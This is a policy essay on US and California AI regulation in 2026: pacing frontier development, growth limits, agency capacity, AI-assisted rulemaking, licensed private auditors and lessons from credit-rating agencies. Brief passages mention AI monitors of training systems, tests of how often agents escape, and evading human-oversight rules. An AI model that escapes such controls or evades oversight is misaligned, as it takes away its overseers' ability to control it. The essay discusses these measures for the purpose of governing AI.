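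CAISI would need the time to hire evaluators, choose measures and write rules, and eighteen months may be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

The wait would also encourage companies to hurry. Suppose the limit allowed one doubling a year, counted from the day it took effect. A company that ran at full speed for the first 18 months would come under the limit at 32 times its original level, while one that voluntarily kept to one doubling a year would come under it at 2.8 times. The law would then preserve that gap. Congress could remove this incentive by counting from the day the bill was introduced.

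Emergency orders would only partly cover the gap. They suit a model that is attacking hospitals, but a model that makes AI research 20% faster may never pose a "serious and immediate danger", even if each of the next five models speeds it up by another 20%. Congress could instead impose a crude rule immediately, such as a 60-day waiting period, and let CAISI replace it later. SB 27 would start its limits on April 1, 2027, less than four months after its introduction.

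### What the extra time is for

Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. The main argument for pacing is that protective work takes time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that spending more on preventing risks is no longer enough, and that AI progress must slow so that prevention can keep up.

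How long a delay in AI development should last depends on what the time is needed for. If regulators mainly need staff and working definitions, a year or two might be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the time is needed to find a reliable way to align superintelligent AI, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. On that view, a 90-day wait between models is far too short. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

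Slowing AI development would also help only if officials could use the extra time. It would not remove the Collingridge dilemma, because people learn about a technology's effects partly by using it. A slowdown that left current models in wide use would give officials more time to observe each generation before the next arrived. A complete halt to new models would give them time to write rules, but they would eventually learn little more about future models.

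### Patients, rivals and power

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If medical advances from AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying all of those advances by a year would result in about six million more deaths.

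A year's delay would be worth the harm it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, since that would save about eight million lives on average. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much, which nobody has measured. The delay may also do less harm than it seems, because drug trials would continue at their usual pace and biologists could keep using the models they already have.

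The objection about foreign competitors is harder to answer. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the output of American models and might steal the models or the methods behind them. How long an American lead would last depends on the size of this effect. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed. If China continues at full speed, the lead is gone in 18 months, but if China slows to 70% because it has less to copy, the lead lasts almost four years. Lifland accepts that a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China, and wants the United States to pause first to show it is serious.

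Broad definitions can cover AI that is already in use. Reason magazine argued in November that the Sanders and Casar ban would criminalize AI that people use today. A ban on recursive self-improvement could do the same, because AI already writes code for the researchers who build its successors. If the ban covered only fully automated research, a company could avoid it by keeping one person in the loop. Someone who approved 10,000 experiments in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. The SAFE AI Act draft tries to prevent this by calling for "meaningful human oversight", but CAISI would have to decide how much time per experiment that requires.

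Finally, these laws would give a few people great power. A Commerce Secretary who can block a model can also favor a friendly company, and the government might keep for itself a system it denied to everyone else. A limit on each company's growth would also protect the leader, because a company in second place could catch up only by growing faster. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, so he has a stake in the limits he supports, even though Anthropic has accepted some of them before its rivals.

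Court appeals and published reasons for each decision would help against favoritism. SB 27's spending threshold would exempt small companies, and a cap on the frontier as a whole would let companies behind it catch up. Power is also concentrated without these laws, since a handful of executives decide how fast AI advances. But a law that moved those decisions to a single official would be an improvement only if someone could overrule that official.

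### An administration that says no and sometimes acts

President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Two weeks earlier, he had told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. The administration has generally sought to avoid new regulators. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House told Congress in its 2026 AI framework to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". All three Commerce Department bills would conflict with that instruction.

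In practice the administration has been stricter. AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In early December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. A president can tighten or drop such arrangements within days, so neither the public nor a company planning a training run for next year can rely on them.

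A veto would be hard to override because that takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Getting a bill to the president is also hard. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

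CSIS's analysis ends in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the politics have changed since then. Democrats will control Congress from January. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. They may want very different guardrails, so the poll is better evidence of public support for some federal law than for a growth limit.

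### The Paris Call and the United Nations

US law cannot bind a laboratory in China, and international efforts are less advanced than the bills in Congress. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

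Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is fast for diplomacy, and governments would still have to put the framework into force. Most of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, so a growth limit they did not accept would not cover most frontier development.

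## Faster regulators: AI inside agencies and licensed private auditors

A limit on AI growth needs an agency that can enforce it. The SAFE AI Act draft would give this job to the Commerce Department's AI testing center. According to Kornbluh, the center has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so the center doesn't need as much as the FDA. But at $300,000 a person for pay and overhead, $10 million would employ about 33 people and leave nothing for computing power.

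Congress could easily raise more money for the center. A 0.1% levy on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic ($100 billion by July) would raise ten times the center's budget. Kornbluh wants a new AI agency to have its own funding source, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does.

More money would not make the usual procedures faster. Two proposals for speeding them up are for agencies to use AI in their own work and for governments to license private auditors to do part of the job.

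### How agencies buy AI

Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, but they buy it slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases in detail. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

Agencies can save time by ordering under an existing contract, but they may lose control over what they get. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this for a planning tool and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award. The military rushed to start Maven, one of its AI programs, so the early contracts lacked clear requirements and officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

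Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical experts. Prices were also hard to judge. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software with license fees of more than $500 million a year, or 50 times the testing center's budget. GAO's review took 18 months, so the newest contract it analyzed was 14 months old when the findings came out.

### What the Supreme Court changed

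Two Supreme Court rulings limit what a new AI agency could do. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means. Judges had previously deferred to an agency's reasonable reading. An agency that stretches an old law to cover a new kind of AI is now more likely to lose in court. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, such as the power to set and revise a compute threshold, and judges must respect that choice.

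On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The Federal Reserve kept its independence in a separate decision the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

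The *Slaughter* ruling makes little difference to the testing center, which is part of the Commerce Department and was never independent. It matters more for Kornbluh's proposal for an expert agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the ruling, the president could dismiss that agency's leaders for blocking a favored company's model. An agency under presidential control might act faster in an emergency, but only if the president wanted it to. The ruling doesn't apply to state officials, which makes state regulation more attractive to people who distrust the White House.

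### Which steps of rulemaking could AI shorten?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed regulation, invite public comment and explain its final decision. If the agency ignores a significant comment, a court may strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious".

AI could help with most of the office work. It could read technical filings, find conflicts with older rules, estimate costs, draft the text, sort the comments and prepare replies. The table shows how this might change the timeline for a rule that takes 36 months. The times are hypothetical, although comment periods often last about 60 days and White House reviews can take 90.

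| Step | Without AI (months) | With AI (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Study the problem and draft a proposal | 14 | 2 |
| White House review | 3 | 3 |
| Public comment | 2 | 2 |
| Read comments and write the final rule | 12 | 2 |
| Second White House review | 3 | 3 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 14 |

At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 15-fold during a 14-month rulemaking, compared with 1,000-fold during a 36-month one. The shorter process is a large improvement, but the rule would still be well behind AI. Even if AI did all the drafting and reading instantly, ten months of waiting would remain, so the process could become at most 3.6 times as fast. Clancy's model of research has the same kind of limit.

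A president could shorten the White House reviews by order. The length of the comment period is easier to justify, because a union or a group of hospitals has to consult its members, even if a large company with good AI might analyze a proposal in a day. Lawsuits can add a year or more, and a judge may suspend the rule in the meantime. Judges could use AI to search the record, but both sides would still need time to find experts and answer each other's arguments.

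Agencies can issue a rule without first taking public comment when they have "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret this exception narrowly. Congress could write a clearer exception for AI. An agency might then issue a temporary rule at once, to protect the public while it took comments, and let the rule expire after six months unless the comments supported keeping it.

AI could probably speed up monitoring more than rulemaking, because an agency doesn't have to ask for public comment before each inspection. Software could check a company's computing records against its declared training runs and flag the differences for a person to investigate.

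### Cheap comments

AI also makes it easier to write comments on proposed rules. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) points out that a detailed comment used to take expert knowledge and perhaps a lawyer's time. These requirements kept many people from commenting, but agencies could also infer from them that the sender had something at stake and probably something worth saying. When GAO surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules.

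That signal was weakening before generative AI. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet rules were fake. Well-funded companies had also learned to flood agencies with technical material that nobody else had the resources to answer, and AI lets many more people do this.

Broughel compares the result to George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, officials who can't tell informed comments from generated ones may discount them all, and people who know something useful will stop submitting comments.

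An agency could use AI to read 22 million comments, but that wouldn't make the comments informative. Agencies could ask commenters to prove who they are and to submit evidence that is harder to fake, such as original test records. This would help with rules about AI companies, which have such records, but it might exclude people whose only evidence is their own experience.

### Better decisions or better paperwork?

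Broughel was replying to Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it. He describes bureaucracy as society's way of perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale, and he thinks AI could improve all four. An agency would notice problems sooner, consider more evidence and keep better records of past decisions. AI could also make the agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine.

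Broughel thinks officials make most decisions before the formal process begins and then use the process to justify them, so he doubts that poor information is the main problem. Suppose the head of an agency has already promised to approve a company's new model. By the end of the day, staff using AI could produce a 500-page analysis supporting approval. The analysis would make the agency look more careful without changing the decision. Broughel calls this "scrutability theater" and wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes.

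Caputo answers that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI too. An opponent's AI could read all 500 pages and find the study that the agency left out. That would help when the flaw is in the documents, but much less if the real reason for the approval was an unrecorded private phone call. Caputo accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary, so the two men disagree mainly about how much AI would achieve without those reforms.

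GAO's findings give Broughel some support. In January 2023 the VA retired an AI system for suicide prevention because the improvement it offered was too small to justify its cost. Officials did not document what they had learned, even though the VA had several other AI projects on the same problem. Four agencies told GAO that they did not systematically record such lessons because no policy required it. AI can't use lessons that were never recorded, so requiring agencies to record them might help more here than better software would.

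Neither Caputo nor Broughel has tested his prediction. To do so, an agency could give AI to some offices and not to others, then compare how often each group changed a proposal after receiving strong evidence against it. If the offices with AI wrote longer justifications but changed their proposals no more often, Broughel would probably be right.

### Disagreements that more information cannot settle

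The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have a broader objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe large language models as a technology for organizing relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. They expect the effects to come from imperfect machines interacting with imperfect institutions, and to be too messy to predict. They reject the idea that artificial general intelligence will produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

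Many choices in AI regulation are about whose interests should count. Suppose a 90-day wait between model releases would reduce the risk of a disaster but delay a medical tool. AI could estimate both effects, but patients, companies and people who fear a disaster might accept both estimates and still disagree about the rule. An agency's procedures let them argue their case and appeal if they lose, and a faster decision would not make the losers accept it.

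Bureaucracies look easy to automate if their only duty is to carry out a leader's program. The newsletter post *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* connects this view with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to shrink the US government. The essay *AI in Government* reports that DOGE planned to use AI to rewrite government rules on a massive scale, and argues that another administration could use the same technology for the public's benefit.

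Farrell and Shalizi's argument is stronger against replacing officials than against giving them better tools. People still make the political choice when software finds an undeclared training run, but the danger grows when software also decides whether to excuse the company. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that automating such discretion could help create an overbearing state. They also warn that a state could become so much weaker than private groups with powerful AI that it loses its legitimacy. Regulators make this second outcome more likely if they refuse to use AI.

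Agencies would also depend on AI from the companies they oversee. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced agreements for government-wide use of AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official might soon use Anthropic's model, Claude, to read the company's safety reports. The testing center could reduce this risk by checking each company's filings with a competitor's model, or by running an open model on its own computers, although open models are some months behind the best ones.

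### Regulators that compete for clients

Private auditors could avoid the slow contracting and low salaries of government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark published the best-known design in 2019 and a fuller version, *Regulatory Markets*, in 2023. Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI companies.

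A regulatory market works as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and can revoke a regulator's license.

For example, one private regulator might require a person to approve every connection between a training system and the internet, while another might rely on an AI monitor. If the monitor worked better, more companies would choose the second regulator. A private regulator could also change its methods within days, without a federal rulemaking, and pay engineers what AI companies pay them. England and Wales have a similar system for lawyers, in which a public board oversees several approved regulators and some law firms can choose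 between them.

The design depends on the government being able to measure outcomes, which is hard when the worst ones are rare. Under the 3/*n* rule for records with no errors, officials would need 300 company-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the annual risk at each company was below 1%. Six companies would take 50 years to build up that record.

Officials would have to use substitute measures, such as how often agents escape during tests or how quickly staff stop them. These measures are useful, but companies and their regulators could focus on the tests and neglect other risks. The government would also need enough expertise to choose good tests and update them as AI improved. Competition between private regulators therefore reduces the testing center's work, but the center still needs skilled staff.

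### California keeps the license and drops much of the market

In September 2026 California passed two laws that could support such a system. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can verify AI models, while AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed later that month, and within about two months a state agency produced a plan to go further. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers.

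*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the plan, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to show that they could shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. Kornbluh says state-licensed auditors would oversee the largest laboratories continuously.

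California would therefore use private expertise but keep more power than a government does in a regulatory market. The state would set common safety standards, and auditors would check whether companies met them. This would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient regulator. But the standards could become outdated while officials revised them, as the EU's compute threshold might.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators introduced AB 1 on December 7, as summarized in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier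 AI research. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

California's existing law, SB 53, relies more on trust. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose evidence that officials can check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But according to Bauer-Kahan's summary, it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face or any other incident in the past year met the law's reporting threshold. If none did, the law failed to collect the evidence legislators most needed.

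### What the credit-rating agencies did

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the US government also relied on private companies to judge risk. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded bonds by how likely they were to be repaid. Since 1975, regulators had used the grades of officially recognized agencies in their rules, for example to decide how much capital some financial firms had to hold. Sellers of mortgage bonds therefore needed a good grade whether or not investors found it informative.

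The sellers also chose and paid the agencies. A bank that expected a low grade from one could go to another. An analyst at Standard & Poor's told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". By 2006, rating complex products such as mortgage bonds brought in about 44% of Moody's revenue. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its highest grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that grade in 2006.

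An AI auditor could be even more dependent on its clients. If three auditors shared six laboratories equally, losing one laboratory would halve an auditor's income. The auditor would also need access to secret models, and a company could make a strict auditor's work slow and unpleasant without openly refusing to cooperate. METR felt some of this pressure when it investigated OpenAI by invitation.

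In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government measures the private regulators' results and can revoke their licenses. The ratings system lacked this safeguard. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over rating agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. So the crisis doesn't prove that a regulatory market for AI would fail.

But the safeguard might not have worked in time. House prices rose until 2006 and few borrowers defaulted, so an official judging the agencies by results would have seen an excellent record. AI auditors could have a similar record until the first serious accident, so officials would have to repeat some of the auditors' tests themselves instead of waiting for bad outcomes.

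Revoking a license is also difficult when there are few firms. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted over its work for Enron, leaving four firms to audit nearly every large American company. Three years later, one of the four, KPMG, admitted to helping clients evade taxes. Prosecutors settled with it, partly because they feared losing another firm. If California had only three qualified AI auditors, it would have a similar reason to be lenient.

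### Who should choose the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned auditors by lottery to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

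This is strong evidence for AB 1's plan to let the state assign evaluators. It applies imperfectly to AI, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a smokestack measurement, but no comparable instrument exists for the risks of an AI model. Assigned evaluators may also hope for a job at the laboratory or come to see its staff as colleagues. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to a different plant after several years.

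Companies can also influence the rules. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both of California's September laws, as well as a July law in Illinois that was the first in the country to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Their support could mean that they want their competitors to face the same rules, or that they expect the audits to be acceptable to them. Mowshowitz rejects the charge that AB 1 is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage, because its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. That is a fair point about who bears the burden, but capture could still happen later, when officials and companies negotiate what counts as passing a test.

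Accountability is easier to preserve if auditors report what they find and officials decide how to respond. Voters can remove a governor who ignores a warning, and a company can challenge a shutdown order in court. In a full regulatory market, a private firm would write the rules, and the public might never see its reasons. Credit rating agencies defended their grades in court as opinions protected by free speech, and the Justice Department settled with Standard & Poor's, for almost $1.4 billion, only in 2015, seven years after the financial crisis. A law could make AI auditors publish their reasons and carry insurance for serious mistakes. It should not protect a company from lawsuits merely because the company passed an audit, since companies would then pay for the certificate whatever its quality, as bond sellers did for ratings.

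A shortage of auditors may limit all of these plans. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits. California, Illinois and the federal task force would compete for the same few experts, as would the testing center if Congress raised its budget. Auditors will probably have to use AI to read most of the records, as METR did at OpenAI, and the best models for that work come from the companies under audit.
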